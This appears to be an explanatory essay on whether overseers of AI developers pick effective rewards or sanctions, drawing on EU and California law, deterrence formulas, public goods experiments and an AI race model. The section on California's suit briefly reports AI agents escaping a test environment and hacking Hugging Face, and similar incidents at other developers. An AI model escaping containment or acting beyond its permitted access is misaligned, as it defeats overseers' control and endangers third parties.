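# How Overseers of AI Developers Choose Between Rewards and Sanctions, and Whether They Choose What Works

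## Rewards, sanctions and what it means for a choice to track effectiveness

Oversight of AI developers means checking how the companies that build AI systems handle the dangers of those systems, and acting on the findings. An overseer is anyone with that task, whether a regulator, a prosecutor, an auditor, or a certifier (a private or public body that examines a developer and attests that it meets a standard). Much of the concern is about frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. When such a company would rather skip a safety measure, an overseer can reward it for complying, penalize it for refusing, do both, or accept a promise instead. Whether overseers choose the tools that work is a separate question from which tools work, and there is little direct evidence on either for frontier AI.

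### Overseers and their tools

The European Union began enforcing the AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, handles these models and can request documents, run evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines. National authorities handle most other AI systems. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. Many of the country's binding rules come from the states. In California, the attorney general can sue, and a state agency will soon designate expert auditors called independent verification organizations.

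A reward is a benefit for compliance, such as money, preference in government purchasing, lighter supervision or protection from liability. California enacted a weak one in September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer to undergo an audit. But if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an earlier draft would have given certified developers much stronger protection, a rebuttable presumption that they had taken reasonable care, which the injured party would have had to disprove.

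A sanction is a penalty for non-compliance, such as a fine, an order, a market ban or public naming. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when the company's AI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state wants court orders, the surrender of profits and civil penalties, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that no court had ruled on any of it. So far the sanction consists of legal bills, bad publicity and the threat of what a court might impose.

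A mixed regime uses rewards and sanctions together or in sequence. The AI Act works this way for general-purpose models. The European Commission offers "streamlined compliance" to companies that sign a voluntary Code of Practice. It promises them less paperwork and focuses its enforcement on whether they keep to the code. The AI Office's power to fine backs up this offer. Many regulators also practise graduated enforcement, which starts with persuasion or questions and turns harsher only if the firm does not comply.

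On 29 September 2026, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal safety controls, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a supervising board committee. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Under the accord itself, a company that broke its promise would lose only some reputation.

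Some instruments are hard to classify as rewards or sanctions. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on guidance, information requests and public disclosure, and sets no penalties for private firms. Public naming is a mild sanction under the definition above. Prabhakar and colleagues warn against treating policy instruments as interchangeable, since voluntary guidance can describe a practice in more detail than a statute yet carry no consequences for a company that ignores it.

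### When a reward or a sanction is large enough

The usual starting point is the economics of crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated the chance of catching an offender and the size of the punishment as things the public chooses, partly through what it spends on police and courts. The same reasoning carries over to a developer. Suppose it saves an amount G by skipping a safety measure, counting both the money it keeps and the value of reaching the market sooner. Let p be the chance that an overseer catches and punishes it, and F the sanction. A developer that cares only about expected money complies if

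p × F ≥ G.

The product p × F is the expected sanction. For a reward R, which a complying developer receives with probability q, the matching condition is

q × R ≥ G.

Suppose, hypothetically, that skipping the measure saves $100 million and the chance of punishment is 10%. The sanction then has to reach $1 billion for the expected penalty to match the saving. If the overseer doubles the chance of punishment to 20%, $500 million is enough. A legal ceiling below $100 million would be too low even if every violation were detected and drew the maximum fine.

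A reward with a 10% chance of being paid must also be at least $1 billion. In the simplest setting, rewards and sanctions of the same size and probability change behaviour equally, which Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2017) call the incentive equivalence result in *Carrots vs. Sticks*. But the two probabilities soon diverge, because a complying company that expects a reward wants to be inspected and will help the inspector, while a violator that fears a sanction will hide. If the developer in the example can summon the certifier itself, the chance of a reward, q, approaches 100% and a reward of about $100 million is enough.

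Whether an overseer should increase the size of a sanction or its probability depends on how high each already is. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a company under India's data protection law for which compliance costs 100 million rupees a year. A breach that the authority detects and punishes brings the maximum fine of 2.5 billion rupees plus a reputational loss of 1 billion, and the joint probability of breach and punishment is 15%. Not complying therefore has an expected cost of 525 million rupees, about five times the cost of complying, and the company would comply at any probability above roughly 3%. The book concludes that the fine is already big enough and that deterrence depends on the authority's capacity to detect breaches.

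That seems right for a company that can comply at little cost. It is less clear for a frontier developer, whose G may include months of lead over its rivals. For such a developer the size of F matters again, and F varies enormously between laws. The European ceiling is a share of worldwide turnover, while the Californian suit asks for $2,500 per proven violation. Violations are also hard to detect. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). If the allegation is true, p for this sort of violation depends heavily on what the developer chooses to disclose.

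So far the inspector makes no mistakes. Suppose now that p is the chance of an inspection, that the inspector takes a complying developer for a violator with probability a, and that he takes a violator for a complier with probability b. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest show that the condition becomes

p × (1 − a − b) × F ≥ G,

with the same correction for rewards. If a and b are both 10%, the hypothetical sanction rises from $1 billion to $1.25 billion. If both are 40%, it rises to $5 billion. A wrongful sanction weakens the incentive because a developer that may pay the fine anyway gains less by behaving well. Paying a reward on the strength of a false report does the same damage from the other side, since the violator collects too. Rewards look especially exposed to this, because every violator has a reason to report that it complied.

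Other departures from the simple case favour one tool or the other. A company that dislikes risk responds more strongly to sanctions, because it can avoid them by complying, whereas with an uncertain reward it pays for the safety measure and may get nothing back. A sanction is limited by what the company owns, and a reward by the overseer's budget. Combining the tools raises the maximum incentive, but the overseer must then act on both compliers and violators. *Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions* (Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov, 2020) extends the standard model to agents who can opt out of the regime. For a developer, opting out could mean keeping a model off one jurisdiction's market.

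### What the tools cost to use

The main asymmetry between rewards and sanctions is that an overseer pays out a reward when a developer complies and carries out a sanction when it does not. If there are ten developers and each use of either tool costs the overseer $1 million, rewards cost $9 million and sanctions $1 million when nine comply. When only one complies, the figures swap. With equal unit costs and no errors, rewards are cheaper when fewer than half comply and sanctions are cheaper when more than half do, a rule that Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest credit to the economist Donald Wittman. Unit costs are rarely equal, though. A fine brings in money, but suing a rich company can occupy a public office for years.

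*Carrots, sticks and the multiplication effect* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2010) describes a further advantage of sanctions. When a company gives in to a threat, the overseer can use the same threat against the next company, whereas a reward is gone once it is paid. An agency with the staff for a single big case could in principle make a whole industry comply, as long as the companies know the order in which it will pursue them and cannot agree to defy it together. The effect grows with the number of companies, so it should be weaker for frontier AI, where there are only a few developers and they could coordinate more easily than ten thousand small firms.

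Whether rewards or sanctions cost less can change over time as compliance changes. In *Adaptive hybridization of carrots and sticks*, Dieckmann and co-authors model an institution with a limited budget that rewards cooperators while they are scarce and switches to punishing defectors once cooperation passes a threshold. In their model, this policy reaches and maintains full cooperation at lower cost than either rewards or sanctions alone.

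Given all this, it is a little puzzling that legal systems use rewards as much as they do. In *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks*, De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci argue that the use of rewards is growing. They explain that rewards do better when the lawmaker does not know what it can reasonably expect from each party, or when it asks much more of some than of others, because a sanction then punishes people who could not have complied at reasonable cost. Both conditions plausibly describe frontier AI, where an overseer may know little about what a safeguard costs or whether it is feasible, and where the demands fall on a handful of firms. But this is still theory, and Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest concede that experimenters have not tested most of the effects they identify.

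### Three yardsticks

"Effective" can mean that a tool produces compliance, leaves society better off on balance, or uses few of the overseer's resources. Most studies come closest to measuring compliance, which means doing what the rule requires, as distinct from reporting that one does.

Greater compliance can reduce net social benefit. Suppose a safety measure is worth $100 to society for each developer that adopts it, and costs developer A $90 and developer B $110. If a $91 sanction for noncompliance is certain to be imposed, only A complies, for a net gain of $10. If the sanction rises to $111, both comply, but B's compliance wastes $10 and the net gain falls to zero. According to Fleury's (2019) summary, *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, Becker drew the general lesson for crime that, because enforcement is itself costly, the best policy minimises society's total loss and leaves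 some offences.

*Both eyes open* (2023) reports a similar result in a model of private regulators who receive incentives for catching unsafe AI companies. Larger incentives improve expected welfare up to a point, but beyond it welfare can fall. The paper attributes this loss to over-regulation, in which good regulators punish companies for fast development even where its benefits to society exceed its risks. How much weight this result deserves for real AI depends on how bad one thinks the worst outcomes are. If a single failure could be catastrophic, the numbers in the A and B example would be very different, and near-total compliance may be justified.

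A policy's cost to the overseer is also separate from its effectiveness. A generous reward may get every developer to comply but exhaust the agency's budget. A voluntary accord costs the government almost nothing to run, but that alone doesn't make it effective.

### What it would mean to track effectiveness

The claim that overseers' choices track effectiveness could mean at least three things. An overseer might pick the best tool at the outset, start with a poor one and move towards the better one through experience, or change course when shown evidence, without having learned anything from its own results. An overseer could choose badly at first and still learn quickly, or ignore its own experience and still respond to a well-designed trial.

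California shows how easy it is to confuse these. Nine days after signing SB 813, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order asking for expert advice on harsher measures, including placing verification organizations inside frontier companies and requiring a government-verified "kill switch" for their models. The state had until May 2027 just to publish its criteria for designating the verifiers, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The governor was therefore considering harsher measures before the new scheme could have produced any results, possibly in response to news of incidents.

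Judging any of the three readings requires knowing which tool works, and enforcement records are a poor guide to that because overseers act most where violations are worst. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in late August 2026 the AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in its informal compliance talks. Anyone who compared those companies with the rest would find worse compliance among the recipients and might conclude that the requests had made compliance worse, when poor compliance had prompted the requests.

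The distortion can also make a tool look more effective than it is. An agency that steps in after a company's worst month will often see an improvement that would have happened anyway, and a reward that only careful companies apply for will seem to make companies careful. The visibility of an incident can also affect which company an overseer sanctions. California sued OpenAI after the most notorious incident of the year, but KPBS notes that Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems hacked into places they should not have. OpenAI's spokesperson complained that the suit "appears to single out" his company.

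Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by assigning the tools at random. The most common design is the public goods experiment, which *The Carrot, Not the Stick, Works Best to Encourage Cooperation* (Bond, 2009) describes. Players decide whether to put money in a common pot, and the experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among all players, including those who gave nothing. Suppose four players each have $10 and the multiplier is 1.6. If all contribute everything, each ends with $16. If one keeps his money while the others contribute, he ends with $22 and they get $12 each. Every dollar in the pot returns only 40 cents to the player who put it there, so each does better by holding back, but if all hold back they stay at $10. The experimenter can then let players, or a leader, spend money to raise or lower someone else's earnings. A tool's leverage is the amount the recipient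 gains or loses per unit spent. A punishment that costs $1 and takes away $3, for example, has a leverage of three. Comparing groups that can reward, groups that can punish and groups that can do neither gives a fairly clean estimate of how each tool affects contributions, and letting groups choose between the tools shows which they prefer. The contribution represents a safety measure that one company pays for and everyone benefits from. The comparison is loose, because the experimenter knows exactly what each player contributed, and no overseer of a frontier developer has that information.

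## Laboratory groups and leaders choosing between reward and punishment

To judge whether people choose well between rewards and punishments, we need to know what each does when people can't choose between them. Sefton, Shupp and Walker (2007) ran one of the few early public goods experiments that tested both. Players saw what everyone had contributed and could then spend 10 cents to raise another player's earnings by 10 cents, a leverage of one. According to *Promoting Cooperation* (Nosenzo and Sefton, 2014), players who could reward others contributed 59% of their money, compared with 43% for players who had no tool. The difference is only weakly significant, and by the last round groups with rewards contributed no more than groups without them.

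Researchers disagree about how well punishment worked in the same experiment. Nosenzo and Sefton list the experiment, which Sefton ran, among the studies in which punishment at a leverage of one had no effect. Sutter, Haigner and Kocher (2008), in *Choosing the carrot or the stick?*, cite it as evidence that punishment raises cooperation and that contributions decay faster with rewards. Both readings could be right if punishment mostly slowed the decay. Contributions were highest when players could both reward and punish, although results from later experiments are mixed on whether combining the two adds anything.

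Leverage seems to matter more than the choice between reward and punishment. In the experiments that Nosenzo and Sefton review, the two work about equally well at a leverage of three. At a leverage of one, rewards mostly fail and the results for punishment are mixed.

### Sixty groups vote on a tool

In a 2010 study in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Sutter and his co-authors let groups choose whether to have punishment or rewards. They put 440 students at the University of Innsbruck in groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. In each round every player received 20 points and decided how many to contribute, and each point contributed returned 0.4 points to every member of the group. In groups with punishment or rewards, a player could then spend 1 point to lower or raise another player's earnings by 1 or 3 points, depending on the version of the experiment. A player could do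 this once per round to each of the others and could not vary the amount.

These are weak tools. A player who keeps all 20 points gains 12 by it, because contributing them would have returned only 8. The three other players together can take 9 points from him at a leverage of three and 3 points at a leverage of one. More generally, if n players are sure to punish at leverage L, the largest contribution they can make worthwhile for a purely selfish player is

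n × L / 0.6.

With three punishers, the total is 15 points at high leverage and 5 at low leverage. Even certain punishment by all three therefore does not meet the condition p × F ≥ G for a full contribution.

The experimenters assigned 50 groups either a tool or no tool. The other 60 groups voted before the first round to choose no tool, punishment or reward. In 40 of these groups both tools had a leverage of one, and in the other 20 both had a leverage of three. Voting cost 10 points, or 5% of the points a player would receive over the ten rounds, and players who abstained were bound by the result. Voters marked every option they would accept. The group repeated the ballot until all its voters agreed on at least one option, and the computer broke any ties at random. One group needed 103 ballots but finished voting in under ten minutes.

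At the low leverage, 71 of 160 players voted. In the first ballot, 47 of them accepted having no tool, 28 accepted reward and 17 accepted punishment. At the high leverage, 48 of 80 players voted, and 38 accepted reward, 18 no tool and 8 punishment. The share of voters accepting reward therefore rose from 39% to 79%, while the share accepting punishment fell from 24% to 17%.

The table gives the outcome of the votes, with average contributions (out of 20) and earnings per player per round.

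| Option and leverage | Contribution when imposed | Earnings when imposed | Groups that ended up with it by vote or lot | Contribution in those groups | Earnings in those groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool (low-leverage ballot) | 6.50 | 23.90 | 25 of 40 | 5.48 | 23.29 |
| Punishment, leverage 1 | 8.79 | 24.37 | 5 of 40 | 16.13 | 29.25 |
| Reward, leverage 1 | 6.62 | 23.97 | 10 of 40 | 8.53 | 25.12 |
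| No tool (high-leverage ballot) | 6.50 | 23.90 | 3 of 20 | 9.17 | 25.51 |
| Punishment, leverage 3 | 12.11 | 24.83 | 0 of 20 | none | none |
| Reward, leverage 3 | 11.20 | 29.37 | 17 of 20 | 14.59 | 32.05 |

Sutter and colleagues conclude that groups typically vote for reward even though punishment is better at sustaining high contributions. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Groups voted heavily for reward only at the high leverage, where no group chose punishment, so we don't know how well punishment would have worked there if groups had chosen it. When the experimenters imposed each tool at that leverage, both raised contributions well above the 6.50 of groups with no tool, and the difference between them (12.11 against 11.20) was not significant.

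The case for punishment rests on the results at low leverage, where groups with punishment contributed almost twice as much as groups with reward. But only five groups had punishment, and in one of them the computer chose it by lot after nobody voted. Those groups may also have been unusual. When the experimenters imposed the same punishment on ten groups, contributions averaged 8.79, about half the 16.13 in the groups that got it after the ballot.

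Sutter and his co-authors attribute this difference to the act of choosing. Free-riders can infer from a vote for punishment that somebody in the group intends to use it, so the threat is believable from the first round. They note that contributions did not depend on how many members had voted. This supports their explanation a little, but it does not rule out that people who want a punishing group are also people who contribute, or who follow through on threats. An experiment could separate the two explanations by letting groups vote and then sometimes overriding the result at random.

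The unanimity rule also makes punishment look less popular than it was. A single voter could veto it, so no group adopted punishment even though eight of the 48 voters were willing to. A majority rule would probably still have favoured reward, because it had far more support.

### A leader who can change tools

In *Motivating Teammates*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach had one person choose between rewards and punishments several times, which can show whether people learn in a way that a single vote before the first round cannot. They put 120 students at the University of Erfurt in 20 teams of six and randomly selected a leader for each team. Before each of three ten-round phases, the leader announced whether she would be able to reward or punish her teammates during that phase. In each round, all six members received 20 tokens to keep or contribute to the team, and contributions were multiplied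 by 1.6. The leader then received another 20 tokens, which she could keep or spend on rewards or punishments, and each token she spent raised or lowered a teammate's earnings by three. Her teammates could not reward or punish her.

The leader had 20 tokens to spend per round, which limited reward more than punishment. A teammate who contributed nothing instead of everything gained about 14.7 tokens, and the leader could cancel that gain with 5 tokens of punishment. Compensating all five teammates for contributing fully would have taken more than 24 tokens of reward. If she used punishment instead, she did not have to spend anything in a round when everyone contributed. This is a small-scale example of the asymmetry between paying everyone who complies and pursuing only those who don't.

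Nineteen of the 20 leaders started with rewards. In the second phase, 12 chose rewards and 8 chose punishments, and in the third, 11 chose rewards and 9 chose punishments. Seven leaders used rewards throughout.

The eight leaders who switched to punishment after the first phase had seen more outright free-riding than the eleven who stayed with rewards. Their teammates contributed nothing 16.6% of the time, against 4.2% in the other teams. Average contributions in their teams were no lower, and they had not earned less. They seem to have reacted to conspicuous offenders rather than to the team's overall performance, so they responded to only some of the evidence.

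Between the last two rounds of the first phase and the first two of the second, contributions rose by 60.4% in teams that switched from rewards to punishment and by 13.6% in teams that kept rewards. Part of the larger rise is probably a rebound, because contributions in the switching teams had slumped in the final round before the change. Comparing whole phases reduces this problem. Across the experiment's 12 switches from reward to punishment, average contributions rose from 9.0 to 11.1 tokens, and they rose in 10 of the 12 teams. Chance alone would produce a change that large about 6 times in 100, so a lasting effect is likely but not firmly established. Leaders also decided when to switch, so the teams that switched and the teams that kept rewards differed from the start.

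The five teams that had punishment in both later phases contributed an average of 14.8 tokens in the last phase, the highest average in the experiment. In the seven teams that had rewards throughout, average contributions fell from 10.6 tokens in the second phase to 8.6 in the third.

Three leaders tried punishment and went back to rewards. During their one phase of punishment they had earned 32.0 tokens per round, while the five leaders who kept using it had earned 47.4. The three may have learned that punishment was not working for them and dropped it. In their last phase, contributions fell to 7.7, the lowest average of all. Gürerk and colleagues suggest that punishment may have made teammates trust their leader less, so that rewards no longer worked as before. With only three teams, this is a guess, but if it is right, an overseer who tries sanctions can't restore the earlier situation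 just by withdrawing them.

The model by Dieckmann and his colleagues also switches from rewards to punishment, but it switches once cooperation is common, whereas the leaders in Erfurt switched because they saw defectors.

The same three economists had reported a similar change in preference in *Science* in 2006. In that experiment, individuals could move between a group with neither rewards nor punishments and a group whose members could use both on each other. People were reluctant to enter the second group at first but later moved to it. Because that group had both tools, and its punishments were much stronger than its rewards, the result shows that people came to accept punishment over having neither tool, but it is weak evidence on whether they prefer punishment to reward. A 2007 working paper by the three compares the two more directly. Players chose repeatedly, and punishment gained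 acceptance over time, possibly because they had met free-riders in the group that relied on rewards.

Groups that have tried punishment do not always choose it. Sutter and colleagues describe an experiment by Botelho and co-authors (2005) in which players tried the game with and without punishment, changing partners as they went, and then chose one version for a final round at much higher stakes. Almost no group chose punishment, which was reasonable because groups had earned less with it.

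### Leaders who have only one tool

Zhang, Elvis and colleagues (2024), in *Can Leading by Example Alone Improve Cooperation?*, also report that leaders prefer rewards, but no leader in their experiment could choose between reward and punishment. They put 160 students at a Chinese university in teams of four for 32 rounds. In 30 of the 40 teams, the computer picked a new leader each round, who contributed first while the others watched. The leader could then reward the others in ten of these teams, punish them in another ten, and do neither in the remaining ten. Rewards and punishments both had a leverage of three. The other ten teams had no leader.

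Contributions averaged 4.69 out of 20 without a leader, 7.61 with a leader who could neither reward nor punish, 12.81 with one who could reward, and 14.36 with one who could punish. Contributions were clearly higher with either power than with neither. The paper concludes that punishment was more effective than reward, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.545).

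The claim about preference rests on how often leaders used the rewards or punishments they had. Over the 32 rounds, leaders gave an average of about 66 rewards and 27 punishments per team, out of 96 opportunities to give either. But leaders normally reward people who contribute and punish people who don't, so in a team where most people contribute, a leader with rewards will act often and a leader with punishments rarely, whatever either would have preferred. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that both tools work when leaders use them, but almost no evidence about which tool leaders would choose.

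A leader may also leave a tool unused, or use it badly. Nosenzo and Sefton tested this with 150 students, who played in groups of three for ten rounds. In some groups every member could reward or punish the others, and in other groups only a randomly selected member, the central monitor, could. Rewards and punishments had a leverage of one. The payoffs gave the monitor the means and a motive to act. A free-rider gained 20 points, but the monitor could withhold a reward worth 24. If the monitor got everyone to contribute and shared the rewards equally, she earned 144 points per round, compared with the 132 she could secure by contributing nothing and keeping her tokens while the others also free-rode.

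Punishment by all members raised contributions to 89% of what players had, compared with 43% when neither punishment nor reward was available. Rewards by all members had almost no effect (45%). When a central monitor did the punishing or rewarding, contributions were 55% with punishment and 56% with reward, and neither figure differs significantly from the 43%.

The averages combine the results of two kinds of monitor. With either tool, about four groups in ten cooperated nearly as well as groups in which everyone could punish, and the other six cooperated about as much as groups with no tool. Some monitors kept the tokens for themselves. Others acted erratically, and monitors with punishments sometimes used them on people who had contributed more than the rest of the group. How monitors behaved therefore mattered more in this experiment than whether they had rewards or punishments. A regulator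 is also a central monitor, so choosing the right instrument may not be enough to fix oversight.

### Whether the choosers were wrong

Judged by contributions alone, people who start with rewards look mistaken, or at least slow. Judged by earnings, many of them were right.

The groups on which Sutter and his co-authors imposed a tool at a leverage of three show why. From contributions alone, players would have earned 27.3 points per round in groups with punishment and 26.7 in groups with rewards. But each punishment took 1 point from the punisher and 3 from the target, while each reward took 1 point from the giver and gave the recipient 3. Punishments lowered earnings by about 2.4 points per player, to 24.8, and rewards raised them by about 2.7, to 29.4. Punishment nearly doubled contributions, but players earned only about 0.9 points more than the 23.9 earned in groups with no tool.

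The same thing happened with leaders. In the experiment of Zhang and her co-authors, the average player earned about 29.9 tokens per round with rewards and 26.8 with punishments, counting three followers for each leader. (The paper's own averages, 26.9 and 26.3, give the one leader as much weight as the three followers together.) In Erfurt, teammates earned 31.2 tokens per round with rewards and 23.2 with punishments, based on the sum of the components that Gürerk and his co-authors list.

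The leaders in Erfurt fared differently from their teams, earning about 43.8 tokens with punishments and 36.2 with rewards, because they spent less on punishing than on rewarding and shared in the larger pot. A leader who cared only about her own income should have chosen punishment from the start, but 19 out of 20 leaders did not. They may have wanted the team to do well, or not foreseen how much they would earn by punishing.

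Earnings are a weaker defense of the voters' choices at a leverage of one, because a reward then just moves a point from one player to another and can enrich the group only by raising contributions. Most groups chose no tool. Groups without a tool earned 23.29 points, compared with 25.12 for groups with rewards and 29.25 for the few with punishment. In hindsight, choosing no tool looks like a mistake, but it is hard to fault, because neither tool made a significant difference when the experimenters imposed it. A voter who had read those results would have had little reason to pay to vote.

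The way support changed with leverage is also evidence about voters' motives. Reward beat having no tool only when a reward was worth three times its cost. If voters had merely disliked punishment and liked being kind, reward should have won at both leverages. Sutter and colleagues compare two standard models of people who care about others. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, people dislike inequality in earnings, and those who dislike it strongly enough should vote for punishment at the high leverage because it lets them discipline free-riders. In Charness and Rabin's model, people care about the group's total and about its poorest member, and they should vote for reward. The votes fit Charness and Rabin's model much better.

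Fear of retaliation is a common explanation for avoiding punishment, and Zhang and colleagues offer it for their leaders. It is somewhat plausible in their experiment, where a follower might become the leader in the next round and take revenge. But people also avoided punishment in Innsbruck, where players never learned who had punished them, and in Erfurt, where nobody could retaliate against the leader. They may have brought the fear with them from ordinary life, where punishers are seldom anonymous, but neither design gave them reason for it. Innsbruck voters, unlike the Erfurt leaders, could still worry about being punished themselves.

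A distaste for punishing people does not explain everything either. In the groups where Sutter and his co-authors imposed the punishment option, players punished on 15% of the possible occasions when leverage was low and 20% when it was high, and they paid for it each time. People seem less reluctant to punish a particular free-rider than to set up a system of punishment before anyone has misbehaved.

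The remaining explanation is inexperience, which probably accounts for a good part of the initial choice. None of the students in Innsbruck had been in a public goods experiment before. Afterwards the experimenters asked how they would vote if the game continued. Most of the voters (72%) would have voted the same way again. Among those who had abstained but would now take part, 27 of 47 favoured punishment at the low leverage, and 22 of 27 favoured reward at the high leverage. So experience pushed some people towards punishment when rewards were weak and confirmed the choice of reward when rewards were strong. This is roughly what one would expect if people were learning which tool earned them more, although voting cost them money and answering the questionnaire did not.

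The length of the game also matters. In Erfurt, leaders punished less as a phase went on, while their spending on rewards showed no such trend. Punishment therefore costs more early than later, and ten rounds may be too few for its benefits to exceed its costs. A group that expects to stay together for years might do better to use punishment and accept the early losses.

### From players to overseers of companies

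The earnings argument is the best defence of the laboratory participants who chose rewards, but it is also the argument that applies least well to AI. In these games, the people who pay for the public good are the same people who benefit from it, so the group's earnings are a fair measure of success. Most of the people a dangerous model could harm do not work for an AI developer, so a regulator whose generous payments to developers led to slightly less safety could not justify that result by the developers' higher earnings.

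The extra money in the game also comes from the experimenter. When a government pays a developer $1 million for complying, the leverage is one, because the developer receives exactly what the government spends. Rewards at that leverage did little in Innsbruck or Nottingham. Lighter paperwork or protection from liability could have a higher leverage, because it may be worth far more to the developer than it costs the overseer. However, some of that gain may come from the people the rule was meant to protect, such as an injured person who can no longer win damages. Punishment in the game destroys money, whereas a fine moves it to the treasury, so the game overstates what fines cost society. A ban on selling a useful model is closer to punishment in the game.

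Sutter and colleagues add that the leverage of rewards has a natural limit while that of punishments has almost none, which they think helps explain why punishments are more common outside the laboratory. An official who picks sanctions may therefore be responding to how much each tool achieves for the resources it takes, as the Innsbruck students were when they picked rewards.

Students playing for small sums may also be easier to influence than companies. The average player earned about €10 in Innsbruck and €15 in Erfurt. In Innsbruck, punishments that could not outweigh the gain from free-riding still raised contributions substantially at the high leverage. People seem to respond to disapproval as well as to the loss of money, and in other experiments even purely symbolic punishments have raised contributions. A company that stands to gain a lead of months over a rival might ignore such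 a sanction, although its employees and customers might not.

The lack of perfect visibility outside the lab is a bigger problem. In Erfurt, leaders moved to punishment after seeing teammates contribute nothing, and they could not have learned this way without seeing the violations. An overseer may not see that a developer has skipped a safety test. If the developer's reports look fine, an overseer who began with rewards would get no signal that the rewards were failing, and could keep giving them for a long time. The overseer would also see far fewer cases than a leader in Erfurt, who had ten rounds of results from five people before each new decision.

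In the laboratory, the people choosing between reward and punishment were also players, who contributed to the pot, shared in it and sometimes paid for punishments out of their own winnings. A regulator's salary doesn't rise when developers comply, so she lacks the income motive that favoured punishment in Erfurt. She also spends the state's money rather than her own, so she has one less reason to use either tool sparingly. Few experiments give an outsider the power to punish. Nosenzo and Sefton mention one, by Baldassarri and Grossman (2011), in which the punisher neither contributed to the public good nor benefited from it. His punishments raised cooperation more when group members had elected him than when the experimenters had appointed him at random.

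## Rewards and punishments in models and experiments of an AI race

Just as the students in these laboratory games gave up a few tokens to cooperate, an AI developer gives up time to take safety precautions, and it may lose the market to a rival that skips them. Several researchers have modelled this race, and in one recent experiment people played it for money. Nearly all of this work is about how rewards and sanctions would affect developers, with little on which of them an overseer would choose.

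### Two developers in a race

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) starts with two developers who compete to be first with some AI technology. In each round, each plays safe or unsafe. Playing safe costs 1 and moves a developer one step forward. Playing unsafe costs nothing and moves a developer s steps, where s is greater than 1. The two share a market income of 4 per round in proportion to their speed. The race is 100 steps long on average, and the winner takes a prize of 10,000, which the two split if they tie. If an unsafe developer wins or ties, there is a probability d that a disaster wipes out everything it has earned.

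The table gives each developer's average earnings per round when unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development. The figures follow from the paper's formulas and standard values.

| Disaster risk (d) | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe, against a safe rival | Safe, against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51 | 69.3 | 137.2 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 51 | 30.8 | 61.0 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 51 | 7.7 | 15.2 | 0.6 |

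A safe developer never gets the prize against an unsafe one, so it earns only 0.6. At a risk of 60%, a developer does better by skipping precautions whatever its rival does, but if both skip them, they earn 30.8 each instead of the 51 they would earn if both were safe. At 10%, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones because the prize arrives sooner and they usually keep it. At 90%, a developer no longer gains by skipping precautions against a safe rival.

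The paper doesn't assume that developers work any of this out. It simulates a population of 100 in which developers tend to copy those who earn more, and occasionally one tries something at random. In a large population, safe conduct spreads more easily than unsafe conduct if it earns more against rivals of whom half are safe and half unsafe. When the prize is much larger than the market income, the developers as a group are better off safe if

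d > 1 − 1/s,

but safe conduct spreads without help only if

d > 1 − 1/(3s).

For s = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe development spreads and leaves the group better off. Above 78%, safe development spreads by itself. Between the two is the dilemma zone, where developers would be better off if they were safe but drift towards unsafe conduct. Han and his co-authors argue that only this zone calls for incentives. Reciprocity doesn't prevent the drift, because a developer that starts safe and then copies its rival's last move is already behind when it first reacts, and the prize goes to whoever is ahead.

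### Slowing a rival down or speeding it up

The paper then adds developers who respond to what their rivals do. A punisher always plays safe, and after a rival's unsafe move it reduces that rival's speed by y and its own by x. A rewarder also plays safe, and it raises a safe rival's speed by y while reducing its own by x. The paper's examples of punishment include reporting misconduct to the authorities or the press and refusing to collaborate. A reward could be shared knowledge or staff.

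In this model, developers police each other, and there is no regulator. A developer that punishes another bears the cost x, which sets it back in the same race it is trying to make safer. A regulator is not in the race, so its costs are staff time and legal fees.

Suppose that s is 1.5 and that x and y are both 1. Punishing then brings the punisher to a complete halt and slows the violator from 1.5 to 0.5. The violator still wins, but it needs about three times as long, so its earnings per round fall from about 152 to about 55 before the risk of disaster. At a risk of 70%, this is enough to change which strategy spreads:

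- Against a half-and-half mix of safe and unsafe rivals, a plain safe developer averages 25.8 and an unsafe one 34.4, so unsafe conduct spreads.
- If punishers replace the plain safe developers, a punisher averages about 25.0 and an unsafe developer about 19.7, so punishers spread.

In a long race with a large prize and x equal to y, punishers spread against unsafe developers if d is above roughly

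1 − 1/(3s − 2x),

which is 60% here. The threshold for rewarders is

1 − (1 + y − x)/(3s).

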